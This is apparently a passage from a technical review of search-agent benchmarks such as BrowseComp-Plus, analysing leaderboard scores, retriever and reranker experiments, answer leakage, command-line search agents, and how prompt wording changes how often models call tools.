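| Agent and search system | Date | Accuracy (%) | GPT-4.1 judge (%) | Evidence recall (%) | Search calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, openJiuwen | Nov 2025 | 80.00 | not given | 54.51 | 6.05 |
| GPT-5, Mixedbread (entered by Agentica) | Dec 2025 | 78.41 | 77.11 | 48.85 | 44.67 |
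| GPT-5, Mixedbread (entered by Mixedbread) | Oct 2025 | 74.10 | 73.25 | 80.29 | 21.22 |
| OpenResearcher (30B), Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Feb 2026 | 60.92 | not given | 75.77 | 41.00 |

Submitters calculate these numbers themselves and email them in. The two GPT-5 entries use the same search system, yet the one with twice as many searches has much lower recall. The two teams probably counted retrieved documents differently, so I would not compare recall between submitters. The score can also differ between runs of the same model and retriever. On the leaderboard, gpt-oss-120B with Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 44.10% in August 2025 and 56.99% in December, when it made more than twice as many searches. The harness column is empty for both entries.

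Newer models have far exceeded these scores. GPT-5.4 reached 94.94% in tests by Vuong and colleagues, higher than GPT-4.1 scored when given the evidence documents directly.

Scores on the original BrowseComp are also close to the maximum. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 91.5% for that model, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. Each score is the model's best at any level of reasoning effort. OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

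These agents all searched the live web, but under different settings. Steel.dev, a site that compiles published BrowseComp scores, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.2% with four copies working in parallel. The open-weight Kimi K3 scored 91.2% when its harness compressed the context during long runs and 90.4% without compression. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic allowed ten million tokens per question and used its own Opus 4.7 as the judge. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had the largest difference in scores between settings, with 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents, according to system card figures reprinted by R&D World (2026).

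Differences of a point or so between the leading models mean little. OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, ran its own test in August 2026 and scored Claude Opus 5 at 89.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 91.3%. Three of the four scores in OpenAI's table are within that interval.

Some of the remaining errors probably come from flawed questions or reference answers. If OpenAI ran all 1,266 questions, GPT-6 Astra missed about 108. Chen and colleagues removed 13 questions as ambiguous and found others with wrong reference answers, but all of these are still in the original BrowseComp.

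## Experiments that change what the agent can find

A score on BrowseComp-Plus depends on what the model learned in training, what the search tool returns and how well the model uses those results. To separate these effects, researchers keep the model fixed and change the search tool. The setups range from giving the model no search tool to giving it every document it needs up front.

### Answering from memory

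In a closed-book run, the model answers with no search tool. Chen and colleagues tested all ten of their models closed-book on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-4.1 answered 3.86% of the questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 2.42% and Search-R1 0.48%. Only o3, with 19.52%, and GPT-5, with 26.18%, scored much higher. Vuong and colleagues later got 4.58% from Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter model trained for search.

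o3 and GPT-5 may simply know more than the others. BrowseComp questions combine public facts, so a model that remembers enough of the web can go through candidates in its reasoning and keep the one that fits every clue. The question writers' filter against GPT-4o and o1 would also push models of that generation towards zero without holding back a later model with a better memory.

The other possibility, suggested by Chen and colleagues, is that the two models saw BrowseComp in training. Another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120B, scored 3.13%, but that doesn't settle the matter because a smaller model can store fewer facts. Testing the models on new questions written in the same way would help, since a model that knows many facts should keep its closed-book score, while one that had seen BrowseComp should score lower.

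Under either explanation, the closed-book score allows a rough correction. GPT-5 answered 70.12% of the questions correctly with its best retriever. If those include all 26.18% that it knew from memory, it also answered 43.94 of the remaining 73.82 percentage points, or about 60% of the questions it didn't know. The share is higher if search made it miss some questions it knew. The same calculation gives about 55% for o3 and 33% for GPT-4.1. GPT-5's lead over o3 shrinks a little, but both remain far ahead of GPT-4.1.

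The correction misses cases in which the model partly remembers something. Two agents may both fail the closed-book run, but one that already suspects the right name needs one search to confirm it, while one with no idea may need twenty.

Models can rely much more on memory when answering Natural Questions. InstructGPT scored 71.4% from memory alone when Kamalloo and colleagues re-marked its answers. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78% on Natural Questions when it could search a copy of Wikipedia. Without a closed-book score for the same model on the same questions, that 78% is weak evidence of good searching.

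### Answers leaked onto the web

An agent with live web access can also come across the answers during the test. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Han and others, *Search-time data contamination*, which found that the model-sharing site Hugging Face alone held 3% of the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Anthropic found that BrowseComp's answers have leaked too.

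A closed-book run can't detect answers that have leaked onto the web, because the model finds them only when it searches. A fixed document collection like the one in BrowseComp-Plus excludes any leak that appears after the collection was built. The model can still recall answers it learned in training, so a careful test needs both a fixed collection and a closed-book run.

Agents that can run commands need a further precaution, since the answer file may be on the same machine. Li and colleagues switched off their agent's web tools and blocked its access to the test data folder.

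### Questions about invented futures

Another approach is to write questions whose answers no model could already know. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 1,608 such questions in *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World*. They started from pairs of real names in 19 fields, such as two footballers or two phone brands. For each pair, one language model wrote questions set in the future, after the tested models' knowledge cutoff. A second model then invented small facts that determine a single answer to each question.

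A third model simulates the search engine and returns four made-up news items for each query. One of them contains a needed fact only if the query is limited to one thing about one name. An agent that pastes in the whole question gets vague commentary instead, so it has to break the question into parts.

Eight models scored between 67.23% and 91.04% when the prompt contained all the invented facts and they didn't have to search. When the same models had to search, their scores fell sharply. Qwen3-32B dropped from 91.04% to 18.35% and Tongyi DeepResearch from 83.40% to 7.40%. The best agent, a 32-billion-parameter model called MindWatcher, dropped from 85.01% to 38.56%. GPT-5, which was tested only with search, scored 33.21%.

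Since the models could reason from the facts when they had them, most of the loss must come from search. Some of it probably comes from the unusual search engine, since a real one would often return something useful for a broad query. Even when the prompt explained how to write a working query, Qwen3-32B reached only 27.24%.

The design prevents agents from answering from memory, but they can still guess correctly. One small model, Youtu Agent 7B, averaged fewer than one search per question and found 0.7% of the facts, yet it answered 5.53% of the questions correctly. Many of the questions compare two names, so an agent can guess between them.

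### Swapping the retriever

The simplest experiment with a working search tool is to replace only the retriever. When Chen and colleagues replaced BM25 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 15.54% to 36.14% and its evidence recall rose from 22.96% to 50.84%. It also made about one fewer search per question.

The first four rows of the table are from Chen and colleagues. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the same comparison on three newer models in *Self-Evolving Search Index*, and the table includes their results.

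| Agent | No search (%) | BM25 (%) | Qwen3-Embedding-8B (%) | Search calls, BM25 then embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.42 | 15.54 | 36.14 | 11.22, 10.24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.86 | 14.58 | 35.42 | 10.35, 8.67 |
| o3 | 19.52 | 49.28 | 63.49 | 25.93, 23.97 |
| GPT-5 | 26.18 | 55.90 | 70.12 | 23.23, 21.74 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | not given | 36.51 | 52.17 | 19.23, 17.53 |
| Kimi K2.5 | not given | 50.96 | 60.00 | 33.98, 29.94 |
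| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not given | 61.93 | 68.43 | 11.20, 11.16 |

Every agent scored higher with the embedding model than with BM25, and none ran more searches. The agents that scored highest with BM25 tended to gain least, and Gemini 3.7 Flash gained only 6.5 points. A capable agent can make up for a weak retriever by writing better queries.

Chen and colleagues measured how much the agents contribute by giving each retriever the full question as a single query. BM25's top five results contained 1.2% of the evidence documents, and the embedding model's contained 14.5%. Even BM25's top thousand results contained only 13.7%. GPT-5, searching with BM25 about 23 times per question, found 61.70%, mostly because it could think of new things to search for.

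The ranking of the two retrievers isn't fixed either. Lee and colleagues left the retriever and the documents unchanged and rewrote the index, the stored text that the retriever compares with each query. Normally a document's own text is its only entry, or key. Their system has a language model add several short keys, each stating something that sets the document apart. A document's score for a query *q* is then that of its best-matching key:

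s(*q*, *d*) = max over keys *k* of *d* of rel(*q*, *k*)

Here rel measures how well one key matches the query. The system writes its own practice queries, checks which documents are retrieved together, and rewrites the keys that don't distinguish them. It rejects any new key that the document doesn't support, and it has no access to the test questions.

The new index raised GPT-5.4-nano's score with BM25 from 36.51% to 64.94% and cut its average number of searches from 19 to 16. With the embedding model, the score rose only from 52.17% to 59.28%. For all four agents that Lee and colleagues tested, BM25 beat the embedding model when both used the new index. BM25's poor results on BrowseComp-Plus are therefore partly due to how the benchmark's creators stored the documents.

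### Rerankers and document readers

A reranker is a second model that improves the order of the retriever's top results before the agent receives them. Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-8B reorder the top 20 documents and gave GPT-4.1 the first five. Accuracy rose from 35.42% to 47.11%, and evidence recall from 36.89% to 51.46%. The number of searches barely changed (8.67 and 8.77), so the gain came from better results per search. For gpt-oss-20B, a small open-weight model, accuracy rose from 34.58% to 40.24%.

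A document reader lets an agent open the documents a search returns, but doesn't change which documents those are. GPT-4.1 gained 8.2 points with one. Qwen3-32B gained much less, rising from 10.36% to 11.69%, but it opened a document on only about one question in four. A small gain may therefore reflect how rarely the agent used the tool more than how useful the tool is.

Making both changes together would probably improve GPT-4.1's score by less than the sum of the separate gains (11.7 and 8.2 points), because some questions that the agent solved by reading further might also have been solvable with a better document near the top of the results.

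### CORE: one model, four search tools

CORE, a harness by Vuong and colleagues, combines several of these changes. They tested its parts on BrowseComp-Plus, using Tongyi DeepResearch as the model in every test.

| What the model had | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No tools | 4.58 |
| Embedding search over passages | 62.61 |
| The same, with reranking and short snippets | 70.84 |
| The same, with context management (full CORE) | 80.12 |

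CORE cuts documents into overlapping passages of up to 1,024 tokens. An embedding model picks 300 passages for each query, and a reranker keeps ten of them. The reranker holds a separate vector for each token. For each token *i* of the query, with vector *hᵢ*, it finds the closest token *j* in the passage, with vector *vⱼ*, and it adds up these best matches:

s(*q*, *p*) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (*hᵢ* · *vⱼ*)

Since the reranker has already compared every pair of tokens, CORE can repeat the sum over short stretches of the passage with almost no extra computation. It returns only the best stretch, roughly a hundred tokens from a full-length passage. The ranking uses the whole passage, which gives the retriever enough context, but the agent reads only the relevant part. This step added 8.23 points.

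Context management added another 9.28 points. It lets the agent ask for more text around a snippet, and it replaces any snippet the agent has already seen with a short reference. The configurations without it could not open documents, so some of the gain probably comes from having a document reader.

The total gain of 17.51 points is relative to a bare search tool, which is a weak baseline. With the same model and passage index, the existing OpenResearcher harness scored 79.88%, only two questions fewer than CORE out of 830. With GPT-5.4, CORE's lead over OpenResearcher grew to 29 questions. CORE was the only one of the three harnesses in that comparison with a reranker, so the result does not isolate the effect of how CORE handles context.

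### Agents with no retriever

Li and colleagues removed the retriever. Their agent searches the raw document files with ordinary command-line tools, such as grep, which finds every line containing a given string. In one example, the agent searches a Wikipedia file for "Spider-Man", keeps only the lines with titles, finds an article called "Spider-Man in film" and searches for that title, which returns a passage about a script by James Cameron. The agent can also chain commands to find only lines that contain both of two rare words, which neither BM25 nor an embedding model can guarantee.

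On all 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.0% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 80.0% with command-line tools. The cost fell from $1,440 to $1,016. The command-line agent solved 176 questions that the retriever agent missed, and the reverse happened on 76. (That difference of 100 questions is 12 points rather than 11, so the two comparisons probably counted a few runs differently.)

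Li and colleagues then checked what the retriever agent had found on the 176 questions it failed. On 34 of them, its searches had returned none of the gold documents, the ones that contain the answer. They had returned some on 83 questions and all on the other 59. On those 59, a third of the failures, the agent may not have recognised that a document contained the answer, or the answer may have been further down the document than the excerpt it saw.

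The gap was even larger with a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano. On a sample of 100 questions, the agent scored 32% with BM25, 45% with the embedding model and 73% with command-line tools. It still reached 61% when it could only read files and run grep.

Part of that gap probably comes from a weak baseline. In *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (Zhuang, Ni et al., 2026), GPT-5.4-nano scored 65% on 100 questions using the usual BM25 search plus a tool for opening whole documents. The paper's version of the command-line agent scored 71%. With so few questions, each score has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so chance could easily produce a six-point gap.

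### Larger collections

In Chen and colleagues' enlarged collection of 9.8 million documents, the two weak agents did worse with the embedding model but slightly better with BM25. Qwen3-32B with BM25 rose from 3.49% to 5.42%. A larger collection can give BM25 a more accurate measure of how rare each word is. The embedding model doesn't get this benefit, and each added page could be an irrelevant one that ranks above the evidence.

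A larger collection hurts command-line agents most, because every broad grep has to search all of it. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection to 200,000 documents for 100 questions, Sonnet 4.6 went from 38.5 tool calls per question to 86.9, and its accuracy fell by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents, it scored 37.5%.

Zhuang and colleagues propose a compromise in which BM25 copies about a thousand files for each query into a folder, and the agent explores only that folder with command-line tools. They compared this with the other two designs using the same model, first on 100,000 documents and then on a million, after adding 900,000 web pages. The table shows accuracy on the same 100 questions at both sizes.

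| Agent | BM25 with a document reader | Command line, whole collection | Command line, folder filled by BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 73%, 70% | 60%, not run | 75%, 83% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68%, 70% | 78%, not run | 77%, 81% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 65%, 61% | 71%, 60% | 64%, 65% |

The folder design did as well or better in the larger collection, though most of the changes were within the margin of error. A version with a table of contents at the top of each file, which Zhuang and colleagues tried only in the smaller collection, scored one to four points higher than the folder design. Searching the whole collection from the command line worked badly at a million documents, where GPT-5.4-nano ran out of time on 33 of the 100 questions, compared with 7 before.

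Those time-outs were partly due to the hardware. Zhuang and colleagues ran everything on a MacBook Air, where the million-document test took about two days. A faster machine would have let some of the runs finish, but it wouldn't have shortened the lists of matches that the agent had to sort through.

The largest collection so far has 553 million documents. Vuong and colleagues used it for 57 BrowseComp-Plus questions. Other researchers had already found support in the collection for every step of those questions. GPT-5.4 scored 68.42% with CORE, compared with 94.94% on the standard benchmark. The 57 questions are a small subset of the original 830, so the difference isn't purely an effect of collection size. None of these experiments has run a strong agent on all 830 questions with a collection close to the size of the web.

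### Documents that only lead to other documents

Researchers usually rate a retrieved document by whether it helps to answer the question. For an agent, a document can also matter because it supplies the next search term. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of a question about which party a certain governor of Hawaii belonged to. The agent's first search returned a passage saying that Linda Lingle was the sixth governor. The passage doesn't mention her party, so it doesn't answer the question on its own, but the agent then found the party by searching for her name.

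They tested how common this is on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, using a 7-billion-parameter model in a ReAct loop with up to four searches. For every document the agent had read, they deleted that one document, kept everything before it the same, and ran the rest of the trajectory again. They then had two measures of each document's usefulness:

- Its usefulness on its own is how much it improves the answer of a model that sees only the question and that document.
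- Its usefulness in the trajectory combines three effects of deleting it, on the final answer, on how much evidence the next query finds, and on the number of searches.

The two measures were almost uncorrelated (−0.026) across 23,322 cases. About 36% of the documents were useful in the trajectory but not on their own. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call these bridge documents.

The 36% share of bridge documents is less informative than it seems, as the paper points out. Only 3.3% of the documents were useful on their own, because a HotpotQA question needs two facts and most passages have at most one. About 37% were useful in the trajectory. If the two measures were independent, 35.6% of the documents would still be bridge documents. The standalone measure is also nearly always zero, so it can't correlate strongly with anything. Replacing it with scores from BM25 and a reranker, which vary much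 more, still gave a correlation close to zero (−0.016), but that check covered only the 41% of cases in which the two scores agreed.

Some of the apparent usefulness may be noise, since removing any document can change the course of a small model's run, and final answers were on average very slightly better after a deletion. Such noise would also push the correlation towards zero.

The agents' queries give more convincing evidence that they pick up names. Of the names that appeared mostly in a search's relevant documents, 6.1% turned up in the agent's next query, compared with 1.5% of names found only in irrelevant documents. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also expected these useful names to come mainly from bridge documents, but their test of this was inconclusive.

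The study covers one small model on a fairly easy benchmark. If the result holds on BrowseComp-Plus, where questions take many more steps, finding documents that answer the question would be the wrong training objective for a retriever.

### Supplying all the evidence

In the most extreme run, GPT-4.1 received every evidence document. GPT-4.1 is the only model that Chen and colleagues tested at every step, so its scores show how much each step changed the results.

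| Search tool for GPT-4.1 | Accuracy (%) | Evidence recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.86 | none |
| BM25 | 14.58 | 16.42 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 35.42 | 36.89 |
| The same, with a document reader | 43.61 | not given |
| The same, with a reranker instead | 47.11 | 51.46 |
| All evidence documents supplied | 93.49 | 100 |

The largest gap, 46 points, is between the best search tool in the table and perfect evidence. GPT-4.1 can clearly reason through most of the questions once it has the documents.

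Retrieval alone does not account for the whole 46 points, because supplying the evidence also removes the distractors and means the model doesn't have to decide what to search for next or when to stop. A perfect retriever would still leave those decisions to the agent. Sonnet 4.6 failed on 59 questions even after its searches had returned every gold document, and such failures would remain with a perfect retriever.

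### When accuracy is higher than evidence recall

An agent's accuracy can be higher than its evidence recall because it can answer a question correctly without finding all of the evidence documents. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, Gemini 3.7 Flash with BM25 answered 61.93% of the questions correctly but found only 50.28% of the evidence documents. For example, an agent that found three of six evidence documents for every question, and answered every question correctly, would have 100% accuracy and 50% recall.

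As in the invented example of the ship, an agent can often settle on the right answer before it has confirmed every clue.

Several documents can also state the same fact. The labels for the collection of 553 million documents include many duplicates, with about 117 relevant documents per question. GPT-5.4 had a recall of 20.44% there but an accuracy of 68.42%, because an agent needs to find only one copy of a fact.

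Memory and guessing may account for some of the difference. In Li and colleagues' sample of 100 questions, GPT-5.4-nano with command-line tools answered 73 correctly, although a gold document (one labelled as containing the answer) appeared in its trajectory for only 70. It therefore answered at least three questions correctly without a gold document. The model may have known or guessed these answers, or found them in unlabelled documents.

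Recall can also be higher than accuracy. With the embedding model, Kimi K2.5 found 73.18% of the evidence documents and answered 60.00% of the questions correctly, while Gemini 3.7 Flash found 57.32% and answered 68.43% correctly. Kimi searched almost three times as often. Gemini was better at turning what it had into an answer, perhaps with help from memory. A closed-book run of both models would show how much memory helped.

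## Experiments that change the prompt wording

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, tested Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model from ByteDance, on BrowseComp-Plus. It scored about 8% with the benchmark's default prompt and 47.8% with their own, much longer prompt. This 40-point gap is the largest reported effect of a prompt on the benchmark, and about twice what GPT-4.1 gained when Chen and colleagues replaced BM25 with an embedding model.

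### A short prompt and a long one

Sun and colleagues adapted their prompt from one for Claude's deep research feature. Where the default prompt mainly asks for step-by-step searching and a cited answer, theirs takes the model through four phases:

1. The model splits the question into clues, thinks of search terms and writes a checklist of every condition the answer must meet.
2. It makes at least five tool calls for a simple question and up to 50 for a complex one. It opens every promising document, never repeats a query, and notes after each call what it has learned.
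3. It looks for each crucial fact in at least two independent sources.
4. Before answering, it goes through the checklist, and it must return to searching if any item is unconfirmed.

The two prompts give different instructions, and a model that follows the long one searches, reads and checks more. The result is good evidence that Seed-OSS-36B can do much better than it does with the default prompt, but it is not evidence that the model is sensitive to how the same instruction is phrased. Sun and colleagues give only one score for each prompt, so it is unclear which of the four phases helped.

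Seed-OSS-36B's 8% score with the default prompt comes from a single sentence in an appendix. If both scores cover the 150 questions set aside for testing, the model got about 12 right with the default prompt and 72 with the long one, a gap far too large to be due to chance. My best guess is that it stopped searching early under the default prompt, as Qwen3-32B does.

The long prompt also needs a large context window. Seed-OSS-36B made 10.8 tool calls per question with a window of about 327,000 tokens, but only 3.8 with a window a tenth that size, where its accuracy was 28.6%. Models also don't follow the numbers in the prompt closely. GPT-4.1 made only 5.6 calls per question in the same harness, barely above the prompt's minimum for a simple question. The harness enforces a tool-call budget but not the minimum in the prompt.

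### Five wordings of the same request

In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested the effect of phrasing by changing a prompt's words while keeping the request the same. They tested six open-weight models of about 8 to 30 billion parameters on questions from five domains: molecules, graphs (networks of nodes and edges), written music, financial tables and mathematics. For each domain they wrote five wordings, which put the parts of the question in a different order and end with a different line, such as "Reply with a single letter" or "Respond with only the option letter". None of the wordings mentions the tools, which are described in a separate text that comes first and stays the same.

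The tools are small programs. For molecules and graphs, one of the tools always returns the answer directly, such as the number of rings in a molecule. For tables and mathematics, the tools return values that the model still has to combine.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how stable the comparison between two models is, since a leaderboard exists to compare models. For models *a* and *b* and a wording *w*, the gap between them is

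D(*w*) = acc_a(*w*) − acc_b(*w*)

and the wording spread of the pair is the largest gap minus the smallest:

S = max D(*w*) − min D(*w*)

If model *a* leads another model by 10 points under one wording and trails it by 5 under another, the spread is 0.15. If a wording lowers every model's score by five points, the spread is zero because the gaps between models don't change.

An agent with tools writes more text than a plain model, has to decide whether to call a tool, and gets new information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore ran the same questions under matched conditions that add or remove these differences. The table shows the main conditions, with mean accuracy on the molecule questions for two of the models.

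| Condition | What happens | Phi-4 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The model answers at once | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Reasoning | The model writes out its reasoning, then answers | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Report supplied | The prompt already contains the tool's result | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Tool loop | The model can call tools, as in a ReAct loop | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Empty tools | Same loop, but every tool returns "no information" | 0.51 | 0.44 |

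The model did no better with empty tools than when it answered directly, so the tool loop helps because of the information in the results. The tool loop and the supplied report give access to the same information, so the difference between them comes mostly from the model's decision to call a tool.

In the molecule domain, the median spread was 0.17 with the tool loop and 0.02 with the report supplied. The models therefore differed in whether they obtained the tool's result, not in whether they could use it. Rerunning the same test changed a pair's spread by at most 0.02 in the multiple-choice domains, so run-to-run variation doesn't explain the result.

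In one example, the question asks for the number of heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen) in a molecule. Qwen3-8B called the atom-counting tool under four of the five prompt wordings and answered correctly each time. Under the fifth, which puts the molecule before the question, it counted the atoms itself in prose, ran out of tokens and got the answer wrong. When the prompt already included the tool's result, it answered correctly under all five wordings.

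The spread across prompt wordings was wider with tools than with reasoning alone in 37 of 60 molecule comparisons (15 pairs of models in four chemical notations) and narrower in two. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had predicted that tools would halve the spread for every pair. With tools, four of the 15 pairs also swapped places, each model leading by more than five points under some wording, while no pair did so without tools. The practical effect was smaller than these results suggest. Choosing the best model under one wording and then scoring it under the other four lost about three points in music and less than one elsewhere.

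### The call-frequency formula

Call frequency is the share of questions on which the model calls a tool at least once. Let c(*w*) be the call frequency under wording *w*, a1 the accuracy on questions where the model made a call, and a0 the accuracy on the rest. Overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by how often each case occurs:

acc(*w*) = c(*w*) · a1 + (1 − c(*w*)) · a0

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in c(*w*) gives

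acc(*w*) = a0 + c(*w*) · (a1 − a0)

Suppose a model answers 50% of questions correctly without a tool call and 95% with one. If one prompt wording leads it to call the tool on 90% of the questions, its accuracy is 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.45 = 0.905. If another wording leads it to call the tool on only 50%, its accuracy is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.725. The model loses 18 points only because it calls the tool less often, since its accuracy with and without a call is unchanged. A second model that scores 0.80 under both wordings would rank below the first model under the first wording and above it under the second.

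Phi-4's molecule scores fit this well. On average, it called a tool on half of the questions. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that models were right at least 97% of the time when they called a tool, and Phi-4 scored 0.52 when it answered directly. Its score was 0.75, halfway between 0.52 and 0.98. Its call frequency varied by 27 points across the wordings, which would change its accuracy by about 12 points.

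The formula is arithmetic, so it is always true, but a1 − a0 is not the effect of making a call. A model may call on the questions it finds hard and answer the easy ones from memory, so a1 − a0 would understate the benefit of calling. The wording can also change a1 and a0. By Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's measure, call frequency accounted for 94% of the change in the gaps between models in molecules, 75% in graphs and 57% in music, but less than 10% in tables and mathematics.

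### Which words change the call frequency

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then changed parts of the molecule prompt one at a time for three models. The table shows the range of each model's call frequency across the five wordings, in percentage points. The last column gives the number of comparisons, out of 12, in which using tools produced a wider spread than answering directly.

| Prompt | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B | Wider spread |
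|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43 | 27 | 22 | 10 |
| Same closing line for every wording | 35 | 21 | 8 | 7 |
| First answer without a call refused | 1 | 14 | 21 | 1 |
| Tool description, rewrite A | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool description, rewrite B | 34 | 30 | 11 | 9 |

With Rewrite A, all three models called a tool on at least 94% of the questions, and the extra spread disappeared. Rewrite B describes the same tools but helped very little. Developers who write tool descriptions therefore affect how stable the benchmark is, probably without knowing it.

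The closing line of the prompt strongly affects how often some models call tools. Llama-3.1-8B called a tool on nearly every graph question under one wording and on fewer than a third under another. When every wording ended with the same sentence, the gap between its highest and lowest call rates fell from 69 percentage points to 9. Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model tested, called a tool on at most 3% of questions when the prompt asked for only the option letter and on at least 61% under the other wordings. The closing line had little effect on Qwen3-8B and Phi-4. The wordings that led to the most calls also differed among the six models, so researchers can't fix the problem by finding one good wording.

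Prompt wording could affect short-answer tests of search agents. For example, Liu and colleagues' prompt for Natural Questions asks for only a short final answer. That instruction could also make some models search less, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Structured tool calls also reduced the effect of wording in some cases. In the main experiment, models had to write a tool's name on a line of plain text. When Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B instead used the tool-call format they were trained on, they called a tool on every molecule question under every wording. Most search agents in 2026 use such a format, so the plain-text results probably overstate how much their call frequency would vary with wording. But even with this format, Mistral-Small-24B's call frequency on table questions ranged from 28% to 90%.

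### From calculators to search engines

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested calculators, table lookups and similar programs, not web search. They used small models from 2024 and 2025. Their formula also applies to web search because it holds for any tool, but the size of the effect depends on the benchmark.

Natural Questions is more like the molecule questions, since one lookup is usually enough and a model that skips the search has to answer from memory. But a search is much less reliable than a program that counts atoms, so a1 would be well below 0.97 and a change in call frequency would lower the score by fewer points.

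BrowseComp-Plus is closer to the table and mathematics domains, where each tool result is only part of the answer. A strong agent that averages more than 20 searches per question probably searches on nearly every question under any sensible prompt, so its call frequency is close to 100% and can't explain much. The prompt wording could still change how many searches it makes, what it searches for and when it stops. In the table domain, tools widened the spread in 15 of 45 comparisons even though call frequency explained almost none of it.

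The supplied-report condition closely resembles a search test in which Chen and colleagues gave models all the evidence documents. They ran it with Qwen3-32B as well as GPT-4.1. Qwen3-32B answered 83.25% of questions correctly with the documents and 10.36% when it had to search for them.

### Permission, encouragement and under-searching

Qwen3-32B averaged only 0.94 searches per question, even though the default prompt includes an explicit instruction to use the search tool. It therefore made no searches on at least 6% of the questions. Its searches returned 7.8% of the evidence documents.

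Qwen3-32B may have reasoned instead of searching. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's tests, the smaller Qwen3-8B called a tool on 84% of the molecule questions with its "thinking" mode off, but on only 12% with it on. Chen and colleagues describe Qwen3-32B as a reasoning model, so they may have run it with thinking on. In contrast, gpt-oss-20B searched more when it reasoned more. On the same benchmark and with the same instruction as Qwen3-32B, it made 1.87 searches per question at its low reasoning setting and 23.87 at its high one, and its accuracy rose from 13.37% to 34.58%. How much a model searches when told to search therefore depends heavily on the model and its settings.

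In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) tested five models with a neutral prompt that allowed them to use tools when helpful but didn't require it. Across factual questions, arithmetic, and tasks such as sorting words, Qwen3-4B called a tool on 7% of the questions with this prompt, while the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B did so on 83%.

They also wrote a "search-heavy" prompt for factual questions. It warns that obscure facts are easy to get wrong from memory and encourages the model to check them by searching. They tested it on 200 questions, such as which country the Valea Seacă River is in, drawn from the PopQA questions about the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects. Under the neutral prompt, Qwen3-4B almost never searched and got 29% right.

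Chen, Siu and colleagues then raised the call frequency without changing the prompt. They compared the model's internal activations on questions where it was likely to call a tool with those on questions where it was unlikely to, and added the difference to its activations while it answered, a technique called steering. With steering, at about 1.1 searches per question, the model's accuracy was 56%. Adding the search-heavy prompt raised accuracy to 58%. That small gain does not measure what the prompt would do alone, since steering had already led the model to search about once per question.

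The steering result compares the same questions under the same prompt, which a1 − a0 does not. Searching raises accuracy by about 27 points here. If accuracy rises in proportion to call frequency, a wording that cut call frequency from 90% to 50% would lower Qwen3-4B's accuracy on these questions by about 11 points. This rough estimate covers only one small model, but it is the closest available to a figure for web search.

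### Tests that reword the question

Other studies reword the question rather than the instructions. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) covers changes that keep a question's meaning, such as adding redundant words to a HotpotQA question. *RARE* (2025) adds typos, synonyms, grammatical changes and irrelevant information. Both concern systems that retrieve documents and then answer, so rewording a question can change which documents they retrieve. An agent writes its own queries, so it might recover from a badly worded question or carry the wording into its first search.

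Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, asked GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents with live web search for product recommendations. They then made small wording changes, such as "best CRM" to "top CRM" (customer management software). They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of brands on both, divided by the number on either. The overlap was 0.288 for rewordings that kept the meaning, compared with 0.50 to 0.61 for repeats of the same prompt. More reasoning effort made almost no difference.

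The result is weaker evidence about benchmarks than it looks. The repeats and the rewordings used different sets of questions, and "recommend a CRM" and "compare top CRMs" are arguably different requests. Overlap also doesn't measure accuracy. Unlike a request for a good product, a BrowseComp-Plus question has only one acceptable answer, so two agents could read quite different pages and still agree on it. Jack and colleagues work at the company Unusual, and their paper criticizes commercial tools that track how often AI assistants mention a brand.

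Two studies from 2026 come closer to measuring accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) divides an agent's accuracy on paraphrased instructions by its accuracy on the originals, and caps the ratio at 1. An agent that falls from 60% to 48% scores 0.8. The paper reports small losses on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, but large drops for several models on GAIA, whose questions often require web search. Because of the cap, an agent that does better on the paraphrases gets the same score as one that doesn't change, so the ratio would not show a result like the one for Seed-OSS-36B.

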